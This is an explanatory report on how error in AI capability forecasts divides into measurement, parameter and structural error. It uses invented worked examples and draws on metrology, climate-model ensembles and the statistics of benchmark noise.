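# How uncertainty in AI capability forecasts divides into parameter, measurement and structural error

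## The three kinds of error in a capability forecast

An AI capability forecast estimates what AI systems will be able to do at a later date. Many such forecasts fit a mathematical model to test results from existing systems and extend the model forward. These forecasts can go wrong in three ways. Measurement error occurs when the test results are noisy or biased. Parameter error occurs when the constants in the model, such as a yearly growth rate, are poorly known. Structural error occurs when the model has the wrong form, such as a straight line where the real trend bends. Here, "AI system" means the language model or agent under test, and "model" on its own means a statistical or forecasting model.

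The test results usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that lets testers compare AI systems. Many benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved. Results can also be expressed as a 50% time horizon, the length of task at which testers estimate that an AI system succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. A one-hour horizon means even odds on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, not that the system can work for an hour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025.

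### A worked example

Suppose testers measure the time horizons of five AI systems released at six-month intervals (the numbers are invented). Because horizons tend to grow exponentially, the forecaster uses a base-2 logarithmic scale, on which each increase of one is a doubling.

| Release (years after the first system) | Measured horizon (minutes) | Log scale (base 2) | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
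| 0 | 16 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 84 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | 111 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 256 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The fitted line minimizes the sum of squared misses. It rises by two doublings a year. Two years after the last system, it reaches 12 on the log scale, which is 4,096 minutes, or about 68 hours.

Now the testers run the fifth system on a fresh set of tasks and get 181 minutes instead of 256, which is half a doubling less. The new line rises by 1.8 doublings a year, and the forecast drops to 42 hours. If the third system's score had fallen by half a doubling instead, the forecast would have dropped only to 64 hours, because the middle point affects the line's height but not its slope. Measurement error in the newest system therefore changes the forecast far more than the same error in the middle of the series.

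The original scores leave the slope uncertain because they scatter around the fitted line by about 0.28 of a doubling. The standard regression formulas turn that scatter into a 95% confidence interval for the slope of 1.43 to 2.57 doublings a year. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose ranges would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies, if its assumptions hold. Rotating the line around its midpoint from the lowest slope in the interval to the highest moves the forecast from 21 hours to 223.

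One assumption is that the trend is straight. If the forecaster adds a squared term to let it bend, the best-fitting curve bends very slightly downwards. Over the two years of data, the curve and the line never differ by more than 4%. Two years after the data end, the curve gives 35 hours and the line gives 68. An upward bend of the same size fits the five points almost as well as the line (the squared misses sum to 0.27, against 0.24) and gives 134 hours.

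The range of 21 to 223 hours includes both of those figures, and so covers this structural error, only because five points leave the slope so uncertain. With a hundred systems over the same two years and the same scatter, the slope's interval would translate into a forecast of 56 to 83 hours. If the real trend had the slight downward bend, the true figure of about 35 hours would lie far outside that range, and even a hundred points would often fail to reveal the bend. *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2014), a set of lecture slides on fitting models to physical data, makes the general point that fitting a wrong model gives wrong constants, and more data makes the analyst surer of them.

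### The general equation

All three changes to the example act on different terms of one equation:

observation = model(inputs; parameters) + structural discrepancy + measurement noise

In symbols, *z* = *f*(*x*, *θ*) + *δ*(*x*) + *ε*. In the example, *z* is the measured horizon on the log scale, *x* is the release date, *f* is the straight line, and *θ* is the line's height and slope. The discrepancy *δ*(*x*) is the gap between the line and the real trend at that date, and *ε* is the gap between the measured horizon and the one a perfect measurement would give.

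The equation comes from work on simulations of physical systems. Engineers commonly adjusted the unknown constants in a computer code until its output matched field observations, then predicted with the adjusted values. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), Kennedy and O'Hagan extended this practice by carrying the remaining uncertainty about the constants into the prediction and adding a correction for the mismatch left over at even the best-fitting constants. One of their test cases was a release of nuclear radiation at Tomsk.

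Their definition of the discrepancy leaves it unclear what the "true" constants are, a problem they raised themselves in a passage that UQ4COVID's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary* reproduces. If the model is wrong, no constants give perfect predictions, so the true ones cannot be defined as those that do. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) still does not settle the question, and calls *θ* the true or best-fitting value. The distinction may not matter in practice for a physical constant, but it probably does for a growth rate of AI capability. Unless progress really follows a straight line on the log scale, there is no true slope, and a forecaster can only estimate the one that best summarises a particular stretch of years.

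Measurement noise and structural discrepancy also differ in shape. Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, notes that analysts often simplify measurement error to a bell curve, whereas model error tends to have a pattern and can be far from bell-shaped. The bend in the example produces a patterned error, which has the same direction at every date beyond the data and grows each year.

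Statisticians had reached a similar division through work on forecasting. *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) developed a programme proposed in *A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, Hodges and colleagues, 1987). Draper wrote a model as a pair, *M* = (*S*, *θ*), where *S* is the structural assumptions and *θ* is the parameters, whose meaning depends on *S*. He complained that analysts routinely search the data for one best structure, then report uncertainty about *θ* as though *S* were certain.

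Draper's main example is the price of oil. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts, who ran ten econometric models under each of 12 scenarios for supply, demand and growth. Under the "reference" scenario, the models' forecasts for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel, and the spread between them implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper weighted all 12 scenarios by plausibility and allowed for prediction error around each model's output, which widened the 90% range to $20–92. Differences between scenarios accounted for about 40% of the variance, differences between models for another 40%, and prediction error for the remaining 20%.

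The revised forecast was still not good, since the actual price lay just under its first percentile, $14. The forum had never estimated prediction error, so Draper had to choose a figure for it, and in the version he reported he used a quarter of each forecast. But the revision used only information available in 1980, and it gave a small probability to an outcome that the original range had all but excluded.

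Searching the data for a model's structure also makes the parameter estimates look more certain than they are. Draper reports a simulation by Adams, who tried 114 strategies for building a regression on data with no real relationship. A valid procedure would have given an average p-value (the probability of a fit at least this good by chance) of 0.5. Every strategy that used the data to select variables averaged below 0.01. A forecaster who tries several curves, keeps the best-looking one and quotes its standard confidence interval runs the same risk.

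### Why the three overlap

The equation separates its terms, but testers observe only their sum. Noise and parameter error overlap most directly, because noisy scores are one reason the slope is uncertain. Suppose two analysts study the five invented systems. One shifts each score at random by a typical 0.28 of a doubling, refits the line, repeats this many times and finds that the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.55 doublings. The other uses the regression formulas to calculate how much uncertainty in the line's height and slope contributes to uncertainty at the forecast date, and also gets 0.55. Both have calculated the same uncertainty, so someone who labels one figure "measurement" and the other "parameters", then combines them as if they were independent, gets 0.78, which is about 40% too high.

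This report counts noise in each data point as measurement error and, where a source allows, lists its effect on the fitted constants separately. But some of the scatter around a trend reflects real differences between systems. One developer's system may be ahead of the trend and another's behind it, and perfect measurement would not remove those differences.

Parameters and discrepancy are harder to separate. A slope of 2.0 with no discrepancy gives the same five fitted values as a slope of 1.8 with a discrepancy that grows by 0.2 a year, so no measurement of those five systems, however precise, can show which description is right. The two differ only in the forecast, which is still 68 hours if the forecaster assumes the extra growth will persist, but 45 hours if the forecaster treats it as temporary and drops it. *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018) recounts that commentators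 pointed out this difficulty in the published discussion of Kennedy and O'Hagan's paper.

A discrepancy term helps, but only within limits. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) explored these with a deliberately simple simulated problem. Leaving the term out could produce biased and over-confident estimates. Including it gave correct predictions inside the range of the data, but they recovered the true constants only when they also supplied realistic prior information about the discrepancy. Forecasts lie outside the range of the data, so the accuracy found inside it may not carry over. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) raises a related objection that a discrepancy fitted to the observed quantity gives no information about the error in a different, unobserved quantity. A forecaster who uses benchmark scores to predict the automation of real jobs has the same problem.

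Structural error can also be mistaken for measurement error. *On the concept of model structural error* warns that when analysts treat all errors as one additive term, errors from different sources compensate for one another, and the model is treated as right and every miss as a measurement error. If a forecaster then fits a straight line to a trend that bends, the line will seem correct and the data slightly noisier than they are.

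### Random and systematic error

Measurement error comes in two forms. Random error varies from one measurement to the next, and averaging four times as many independent measurements halves the random error in the average. Systematic error, or bias, pushes every measurement in the same direction, so averaging does not reduce it.

How much a bias affects a forecast depends on whether the bias changes over time. If the human timings behind the five invented horizons were all 25% too long, every horizon and the forecast would be 25% too high, but the growth rate would be right. If instead the test questions gradually leaked into the training data of newer systems, inflating the measured horizons by a further quarter of a doubling each year, the true growth rate would be 1.75 doublings a year and the true forecast 34 hours, half of what the line gives. Rerunning the five systems on the same questions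 would not reveal this bias.

Sarma and colleagues write that researchers have documented such leaks, known as contamination, across widely used evaluation suites. They also write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the test can no longer separate them. (Language models drafted most of their report, and the human authors checked it.) Contamination inflates later scores and saturation holds them down, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

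Physics has long had the same problem. Draper notes that every 20 years or so, physicists have adopted a new value for the speed of light that is inconsistent with the earlier error bands. Those bands allowed for random error but not bias. He proposes writing each measurement as *x*<sub>ij</sub> = *μ* + *b*<sub>i</sub> + *e*<sub>ij</sub>, where *μ* is the true value, *b*<sub>i</sub> is the bias of experiment *i*, and *e*<sub>ij</sub> is the random error of its *j*th repetition. Repeating one experiment reduces only the random error. If different experiments don't share the same biases, comparing their results shows how large the biases are, and averaging the results reduces their effect.

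AI testing has the same layers of error. Running the same tasks more times reduces the error from variation in an AI system's answers, but not the error from an unlucky choice of tasks. Testers need more tasks to reduce that error, and a differently built benchmark to fix a fault that all the tasks share.

Fitting the trend to more AI systems reduces parameter error. Nine systems in the same two years, with the same scatter, would narrow the slope's interval in the example from 1.43–2.57 to 1.65–2.35. Five systems spread over four years would narrow it more, to 1.72–2.28, though a longer period also gives the trend more time to change.

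The main tool for structural error is a set of rival models, which expose the error more than they reduce it. *A framework for dealing with uncertainty due to model structure error* reports that people in environmental modelling often acknowledge structure as the main source of uncertainty but rarely examine it, because a traditional analysis considers only one conceptual model. There are also too many possible structures to choose among them from the data alone. Draper notes that a fully general model of just ten yes-or-no outcomes already has more than 1,000 free dimensions. He advises looking for alternatives that are plausible given the data and make substantially different predictions. A second straight line with a slightly different slope therefore adds little to the invented forecast, but the two faint bends, at 35 and 134 hours, are worth including.

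## How an error budget is computed, and the independence it assumes

An error budget lists the sources of uncertainty in one result, with the size of each and a rule for combining them. Suppose a forecaster puts the parameter error in a time-horizon forecast at 0.5 doublings, the measurement error at 0.7 and the structural error at 1.0, each as a standard deviation (these numbers are invented too). Adding them gives 2.2 doublings, which would be right only if the three errors always rose and fell together. Independent errors often partly cancel, so their combined standard deviation is smaller.

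### Root-sum-of-squares

The usual rule for independent errors comes from metrology, the science of measurement. JCGM (2008), a joint committee of international measurement and standards bodies, sets it out in the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*. A result *y* is a function *f* of several inputs *x*<sub>i</sub>, and each input has a standard uncertainty *u*(*x*<sub>i</sub>), meaning its uncertainty as a standard deviation. The combined uncertainty follows from

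*u*²(*y*) = Σ (∂*f*/∂*x*<sub>i</sub>)² *u*²(*x*<sub>i</sub>)

The derivative ∂*f*/∂*x*<sub>i</sub> is the change in the result per unit of change in that input. In the forecaster's budget, all three errors are already in doublings of the final forecast, so each derivative is 1 and only the squares remain:

√(0.5² + 0.7² + 1.0²) = √1.74 = 1.32 doublings

On a bell curve, 95% of outcomes lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. Here that distance is 2.6 doublings, or a factor of six, so the 95% range around the 68-hour forecast from the five invented systems is 11 to 410 hours.

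Dividing each square by 1.74 gives each source's share of the variance, which is 14% for parameter error, 28% for measurement error and 57% for structural error. Squaring gives the largest error disproportionate weight, so halving the structural error would reduce the total to 0.99 doublings, while removing the parameter error would reduce it only to 1.22.

Some of the sizes in a budget come from repeated observations, and others from judgement, past experience or a manufacturer's specifications. JCGM calls these Type A and Type B evaluations and combines them in the same formula. In one of its examples, repeated voltmeter readings leave an uncertainty of 12 microvolts in their average. The manufacturer guarantees the meter to within 15 microvolts. If the meter's error is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range, its standard deviation is 15/√3, or 8.7 microvolts. The two uncertainties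 combine to give a total of 15 microvolts.

A forecaster can treat structural error in the same way. If she can say only that the choice of curve might move the forecast by up to 1.7 doublings in either direction, the standard deviation is 1.0. An estimate based on judgment like this may be no less reliable than a statistical one. JCGM points out that a standard deviation estimated from ten observations is itself uncertain by 24%, and one from 50 observations by 10%.

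To correct structural error, JCGM adds inputs to *f* when the data show that *f* does not describe the measurement well enough. For instance, if a resistor's temperature is uneven, the analyst adds a term for the variation. This works where further measurement can reveal the fault. No one can yet measure the AI systems of two years from now, so the structural entry in a forecast's budget is mostly Type B.

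### Correlated errors

When errors are correlated, the formula needs an extra term for each pair:

*u*²(*y*) = Σ *c*<sub>i</sub>² *u*<sub>i</sub>² + 2 Σ<sub>i<j</sub> *c*<sub>i</sub> *c*<sub>j</sub> *u*<sub>i</sub> *u*<sub>j</sub> *r*<sub>ij</sub>

Here *c*<sub>i</sub> is the derivative from the first formula, *u*<sub>i</sub> is short for *u*(*x*<sub>i</sub>), and *r*<sub>ij</sub> is the correlation between two errors, from −1 to +1. JCGM illustrates the effect of correlation with ten 1,000-ohm resistors joined end to end. All ten were calibrated against the same standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohms. Any error in the standard shifts all ten values by the same amount, so the uncertainty of the chain is 10 × 0.1 = 1 ohm. Root-sum-of-squares, which assumes the errors are independent, gives 0.32 ohms, less than a third of the correct value.

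In the forecaster's budget, measurement and structural error could easily be correlated. As a benchmark nears saturation, it understates the ability of the newest AI systems, and the flattened scores also make a curve that levels off look like the right one. Both errors push the forecast down. If their correlation is 0.5, it adds 2 × 0.7 × 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.70 to the variance, and the total error becomes √2.44 = 1.56 doublings.

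| Source | Standard deviation | Share if independent | Share if measurement and structure correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | 0.5 | 14% | 10% |
| Measurement | 0.7 | 28% | 20% |
| Structure | 1.0 | 57% | 41% |
| Measurement and structure jointly | – | 0% | 29% |
| Total | 1.32 or 1.56 | 100% | 100% |

The 95% range around 68 hours widens to 8–570 hours, although no single error has grown. The correlation between measurement and structural error now accounts for 29% of the variance, which belongs to neither error alone. An analyst can split this share equally between the two or assign it all to one, but the mathematics doesn't favour either choice. The correlation also makes better data more valuable. Removing the measurement error would also remove the shared term, cutting the total from 1.56 to 1.12. If the errors were independent, it would cut the total from 1.32 to 1.12.

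Errors can also offset each other. With a correlation of −0.5, the total is 1.02, barely more than the structural error alone, and the three separate shares add up to 167%. Across all possible correlations between these two errors, the total ranges from 0.58 to 1.77. Forecasters rarely have data on the correlation, but leaving it out of the budget amounts to assuming it is zero.

JCGM also warns against counting one effect twice, as in the earlier case of the two analysts who both arrived at 0.55 doublings. The budget should include a judged component only to the extent that its effect is not already in the scatter of the observations.

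### Variance within and between groups

The law of total variance splits uncertainty without derivatives and without assuming independence. If *Y* is the result and *G* is the group it falls in, then

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *G*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *G*])

The first term is the average variance within groups, and the second is the variance of the group averages. The law holds whenever the variance is finite.

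*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applies it to benchmark answers scored right or wrong. The paper tests an AI system on several wordings of each question that leave the correct answer unchanged, and treats each question as a group. Suppose a system answers four questions in ten wordings each and gets 10, 9, 5 and 0 right. Its overall accuracy is 60%, and the variance of its scores is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The average variance within questions is 0.085, or 35% of the total. The other 65% is between questions, because some are consistently easier for the system than others.

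The arithmetic is exact, but a component's label may not describe everything the component contains. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question once, so their within-question variance mixes the effect of wording with the randomness of the system's answers, and they call it an upper bound on the effect of wording. This variance also includes the effect of any wording that lowers scores on some questions but not on others. If the analyst grouped the answers by wording instead, that effect would be counted in the share attributed to questions.

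For a forecast, the groups can be rival models, such as different growth curves fitted to the same AI data. Variance within each model is parameter error, and variance between the models' average forecasts is structural error. In the earlier example, the straight line gave 68 hours and the two faint bends gave 35 and 134. On the log scale, each bend is 0.97 doublings from the line, and each curve has a parameter error of 0.55 doublings if the forecaster holds the amount of bend fixed. Structural error accounts for 67% of the variance if the three curves get equal weight, and 24% if the line gets 90% of the weight and each bend gets 5%.

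The forecaster has to choose those weights mostly by judgement, since all three curves fit the five points about equally well. A structural share computed this way therefore depends partly on how plausible the forecaster finds the alternative curves.

### The hierarchical bootstrap

Formulas become awkward when the data have several layers, as AI test results do. A benchmark may have families of similar tasks, several tasks in each family, and several runs of each task. The hierarchical bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated resampling:

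1. Draw as many task families as the benchmark has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each drawn task, draw runs in the same way.
4. Recalculate the result, such as a time horizon, from the resampled data.
5. Repeat thousands of times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

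Resampling one layer at a time roughly estimates how much each layer contributes. The method assumes that the top-level groups, also called clusters, are independent draws from the population of interest and that there are enough of them to represent it. A benchmark with 200 tasks in five families has a top-level sample size of five.

With few clusters, the intervals are too narrow for two reasons. Resampling treats the observed clusters as the whole population, which shrinks the estimated standard deviation by a factor of √((*n* − 1)/*n*) for *n* clusters. The reduction is 3% for 16 clusters and 11% for five. The interval also does not account for uncertainty in the standard deviation itself. With a large sample, a 95% interval needs to extend 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, but with 16 clusters it needs 2.13, and with five it needs 2.78. If the cluster averages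 follow a bell curve, the two errors together reduce the coverage of a nominal 95% interval to about 92% with 16 clusters and 85% with five.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested this by simulating 1,000 studies of how much time AI assistance saves. Each worker was a cluster of 15 tasks, and the effect of the AI tool varied from worker to worker. Lijo counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true value.

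| Method | 16 workers | 60 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap over tasks, ignoring workers | 87.8% | 89.0% |
| Bootstrap over workers | 91.0% | 93.6% |
| Leave-one-worker-out jackknife with *t* multiplier | 95.0% | 94.9% |

The jackknife recalculates the result with each worker left out in turn, estimates the uncertainty from how much the results differ, and applies the larger multiplier that small samples need. The simulation's 91% for 16 workers is close to the 92% that the general argument predicts, although the simulation did not involve AI benchmarks. With a sample of 1,000 studies, each figure is uncertain by about two percentage points, so the shortfall is clear at 16 workers but marginal at 60. Adding workers barely helped the bootstrap over tasks, because that method does not account for differences between workers.

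The correction can change whether an interval includes zero. In METR's trial of experienced software developers, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. METR estimated that the tools made them 19% slower, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. Lijo's jackknife gives an interval of −0.2% to 42% for the same data, which barely includes zero. METR's appendix includes several other small-sample corrections, and Lijo does not claim that any one interval is correct.

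### One source at a time, and Sobol indices

Many sensitivity analyses change one assumption while holding the others at their central values, then rank the assumptions by how far the forecast moves. METR mostly used this method for its chart of the uncertainty in its forecast of month-long tasks. JCGM allows the same procedure for estimating the derivatives in its formula. The method takes little work and is easy to explain, but it misses interactions, where the effect of one assumption depends on the value of another.

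Suppose the future growth in time horizons is a yearly rate multiplied by the number of years before progress stalls. The forecaster puts the rate at 2 doublings a year and the duration at 2 years, each with a standard deviation of 1, and treats them as independent. The central forecast is 4 doublings. Raising or lowering either input by one standard deviation moves the forecast by 2 doublings, so root-sum-of-squares gives √(2² + 2²) = 2.83. The true standard deviation is 3, because the variance of the product is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, where the extra 1 comes from the interaction between the two inputs.

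The formula misses it because it treats *f* as a straight line near the central values. JCGM gives additional terms for cases where *f* curves strongly, and these terms supply exactly the missing 1 here if the inputs follow bell curves. An alternative is the Monte Carlo method that ISO (2011) sets out in a supplement to the *Guide*, which draws all the inputs at random many times and recalculates the result each time.

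The interaction has a larger effect on the extremes than on the total. If both inputs are one standard deviation high, growth is 3 × 3 = 9 doublings, which is 5 above the central forecast, whereas adding the two separate effects would give 4. In some models, changing one input at a time shows no effect. For example, if a forecast multiplies the share of AI research that AI systems have automated by the speed-up from automation, and the central case sets the share to zero, changing the speed-up has no effect, even though it could matter a great deal in every scenario where the share is above zero.

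Sobol indices, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol introduced, divide up the variance while all the inputs vary at once. Each input has two:

First-order index: *S*<sub>i</sub> = Var(E[*Y* | *X*<sub>i</sub>]) / Var(*Y*)

Total index: *S*<sub>Ti</sub> = E[Var(*Y* | all inputs except *X*<sub>i</sub>)] / Var(*Y*)

An input's first-order index is the share of variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned that input's true value. Its total index is the share that would remain, on average, if she learned the true values of all the other inputs, so it includes interactions. In the growth example, rate and duration each have a first-order index of 4/9 (44%) and a total index of 5/9 (56%). The difference of 1/9 (11%) is their interaction, which is counted in both total indices, so the two add up to more than 100%. In Romanou and colleagues' split, the between-question share is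 the first-order index of the question, and the within-question share is the total index of everything else.

Analysts usually estimate the indices by drawing two large sets of random inputs and exchanging one input at a time between them. For *k* inputs and *N* draws, a standard version needs *N*(*k* + 2) evaluations, or 50,000 for three inputs and 10,000 draws. A forecasting model small enough for a spreadsheet can run that many times in seconds, but rerunning an AI system on a benchmark 50,000 times would take far longer.

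Sobol indices in this form still assume independent inputs. With the correlation of 0.5 in the forecaster's budget, measurement error has a first-order index of 59%, because learning it would also reveal something about the structural error. Its total index is only 15%, because knowing the structural error already reveals part of the measurement error. With independent inputs, the total index is never smaller than the first-order index. When inputs are correlated, the share due to measurement depends on what the analyst assumes would be learned, and in what order.

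### Spread across rival models

None of these methods produces a size for structural error on its own. The most common way to get one is to collect several models and measure how far their forecasts differ. Climate science has the best-known example. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, took temperature projections from 15 global climate models, each run under three scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions, and divided the uncertainty into three parts:

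- **Internal variability** is the natural fluctuation of the climate. Hawkins and Sutton fitted a smooth curve (a fourth-order polynomial) to each of the 45 projections, took the variance of what was left over, and averaged it across models. They assumed that it stays constant over time.
- **Model uncertainty** is the variance between the smooth curves of different climate models under the same scenario, averaged over the three scenarios. Models that reproduced the observed warming up to 2000 more closely received more weight.
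- **Scenario uncertainty** is the variance between the three scenarios, after averaging over the models in each.

They then added the three variances, on the assumption that the sources do not interact.

The categories only partly match those of an AI forecast. Internal variability is more like the real differences between AI systems around a trend than like measurement error. Scenario uncertainty concerns an outside input, such as future spending on computing power in an AI forecast. Model uncertainty is the closest to structural error, but it includes some parameter error because each research group also chooses and tunes its own constants. Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020) point out in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* that the standard archives of model runs are not enough to separate structural error from parameter error. Separating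 them would take many runs of each model with different constants.

The shares change greatly with lead time, the time between making a forecast and the date it is for. For the first decade ahead, internal variability accounts for 40–60% of the uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty is the largest part almost everywhere, and exceeds 70% at high latitudes. By the ninth decade, scenario uncertainty is the largest part over much of the globe, though model uncertainty is still the largest at high latitudes. The share from internal variability falls over this period because the other two sources grow, not because internal variability shrinks.

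The three invented growth curves behave similarly. With equal weights, structural error accounts for 23% of the variance half a year after the data end, 67% after two years and 86% after four. Uncertainty about the slope grows roughly in proportion to the distance from the middle of the data, whereas the effect of a bend in the curve grows with the square of that distance. A claim that one source of error dominates a forecast therefore means little unless it specifies the date being forecast.

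The shares also depend on the method. Hawkins and Sutton estimated that, at a lead time of 40 years, the uncertainty from internal variability is about 0.1 of the expected warming. Cox and Stephenson had earlier put it at about 0.4, using a much simpler climate model. They represented model uncertainty by changing one constant, so they captured parameter error rather than structural error.

Lehner and colleagues tested Hawkins and Sutton's method on seven sets of climate projections. In each set, a single model had simulated the same future between 16 and 100 times from different starting conditions. They applied the method to runs of one model as though each run came from a different model. The correct model uncertainty was therefore zero, and any that the method found was an error. For global temperature, this error peaked at about 10% of the total uncertainty and fell below 5% by 2040.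 For the British Isles, it reached between 10% and 50%, depending on the model, because a smooth curve fitted to one noisy run absorbs some of the noise, which is then counted as a difference between models. An AI forecaster could run a similar check by simulating noisy scores from one known trend and measuring how much "structural" error the analysis finds.

They also conceded that adding the variances is "strictly speaking" not valid, because model and scenario uncertainty are not fully separate. Earlier work that included interaction terms reached similar results, so this matters less in practice than it might. The choice of models matters more. For local temperatures in 2045–2054, averaged over the globe, model uncertainty accounted for 26% of the variance and scenario uncertainty for 65% in the fifth generation of climate models. In the sixth generation, the two figures were reversed.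 Lehner and colleagues attribute this partly to a wider range of climate sensitivity among the newer models and partly to the scenarios starting later, which gives them less time to diverge.

### Models that share their errors

Hawkins and Sutton acknowledged that they had measured how far models disagree with each other, not how far they are from the truth, and that their estimates were probably lower limits. This difference would matter less if the models were independent. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence against independence in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*. Research groups share literature, evaluation data, ways of representing physical processes and even sections of code, so some models with different names are near duplicates. Kuma and colleagues (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*,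 found that the problem had worsened between the fifth and sixth generations of models.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this can hide. Suppose the errors of *n* models all have variance *σ*² and each pair has correlation *ρ*. The expected variance between the models is then only (1 − *ρ*)*σ*², because the part of the error that they share moves them all together. With a correlation of 0.5, the spread reveals half of the true error variance. Averaging the models doesn't help much either, since their average is only as accurate as that of

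*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent models. For 15 models with a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. JCGM's ten resistors are the extreme case, where all the errors are identical and comparing the resistors with one another would reveal nothing.

If the forecaster's 1.0 doublings of structural error came from the spread of such models, the true structural error would be 1.41 doublings. The total would rise from 1.32 to 1.66 doublings, and the structural share from 57% to 73%. She could not learn this from the models' forecasts alone, because *ρ* depends on how far those forecasts are from the truth.

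RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists, notes that even models with entirely separate histories can agree because they share a false assumption about the real world. Shared code is a minor concern for AI growth models because they are easy to write from scratch. But if two curves are fitted to the same time horizons, any fault in the tasks used to measure those horizons affects both, and both may depend on the assumption that the causes of past growth will continue.

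Climate researchers have tried to reduce the problem by accounting for which models are related. According to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *More accurate quantification of model-to-model agreement*, Maher and her co-authors compared six largely independent climate models and sorted a larger collection into small groups that share an atmospheric component. Jebeile and Barberousse (2021) argue in *Model spread and progress in climate modelling* that making models more independent does more to improve their combined results than making them agree. That may mean accepting a larger structural entry in an error budget, since a new model built on different assumptions will often disagree with the existing ones.

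## A benchmark score: variation between questions and between repeated answers

A single benchmark score involves no trend or growth rate, so its only error is measurement error. An AI system that answers 82 of 164 questions correctly could have scored differently on another set of equally suitable questions, which might have been easier or harder for it. It could also have scored differently on the same questions, because language models pick their words partly at random. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation from the choice of questions data noise and the variation from repeated answers prediction noise. Both are random errors. Flawed questions also add error, as do the judges, prompts and software around a test.

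The framework comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who borrowed it from the design of experiments in other sciences. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of similar questions. On each question the system has a long-run success rate, *x*<sub>i</sub>. With *N* questions and *K* answers to each, the law of total variance gives

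Var(score) = (*V*<sub>data</sub> + *V*<sub>pred</sub>/*K*) / *N*

Here *V*<sub>data</sub> is the variance of the success rates across questions. *V*<sub>pred</sub> is the average variance of answers to the same question, which for right-or-wrong scoring is the average of *x*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *x*<sub>i</sub>). Adding questions shrinks both terms, but collecting more answers per question shrinks only the *V*<sub>pred</sub> term.

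### A ten-question test

Suppose a system answers ten questions five times each and gets 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 right. Its score is 25 out of 50, or 50%, and the total variance of one answer to a randomly chosen question is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Splitting the total variance directly gives 0.138 between questions and 0.112 within them. But five answers per question give only a rough estimate of each success rate, which makes the questions look more different than they are. Wang's correction divides the within-question variance by *K* − 1, here 0.112/4 = 0.028, and moves that amount from the between-question (data) part to the within-question (prediction) part.

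| Component | Direct split | Corrected | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data variance | 0.138 | 0.110 | 44% |
| Prediction variance | 0.112 | 0.140 | 56% |
| Total | 0.250 | 0.250 | 100% |

With one answer to each of ten questions, the standard error (the standard deviation of the score across repeated tests) is √(0.25/10), or 15.8 percentage points. Five answers per question reduce it to 11.7 points, and adding more answers cannot reduce it below 10.5. One answer to each of 20 questions would give 11.2 points, which is slightly lower than the standard error from 50 answers to ten questions.

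### Comparing two systems

HumanEval, a test of Python programming, has 164 questions. For a system with 50% accuracy that answers each question once, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 164) = 0.039, or about 4 points.

An evaluator usually wants to compare two systems. If both have this standard error and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times as large, or 5.5 points. The difference is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds 1.96 × 5.5, or about 11 points, so scores of 50% and 60% do not differ significantly.

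The calculation wastes information if both systems answered the same questions. An unusually hard set lowers both scores, so part of the data noise cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other, question by question. The rule for correlated errors then gives a smaller variance:

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

Suppose a second system takes the ten-question test with the same variances as the first, and the two systems' success rates have a correlation of 0.9 across questions.

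| Variance of the difference, one answer per question | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.220 | 0.022 |
| Prediction | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| Total | 0.500 | 0.302 |
| Data share | 44% | 7% |

Pairing does not reduce prediction noise, because one system's luck on a question has no connection with the other's. Averaging repeated answers does reduce it, and after pairing there is little else left. The two methods therefore achieve much more together than either does alone, as Wang's figures for typical pairs of systems on HumanEval show:

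| Analysis | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference needed for significance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 5.5 | 11 |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

(Wang's own table rounds the first row up to 6 and 12.)

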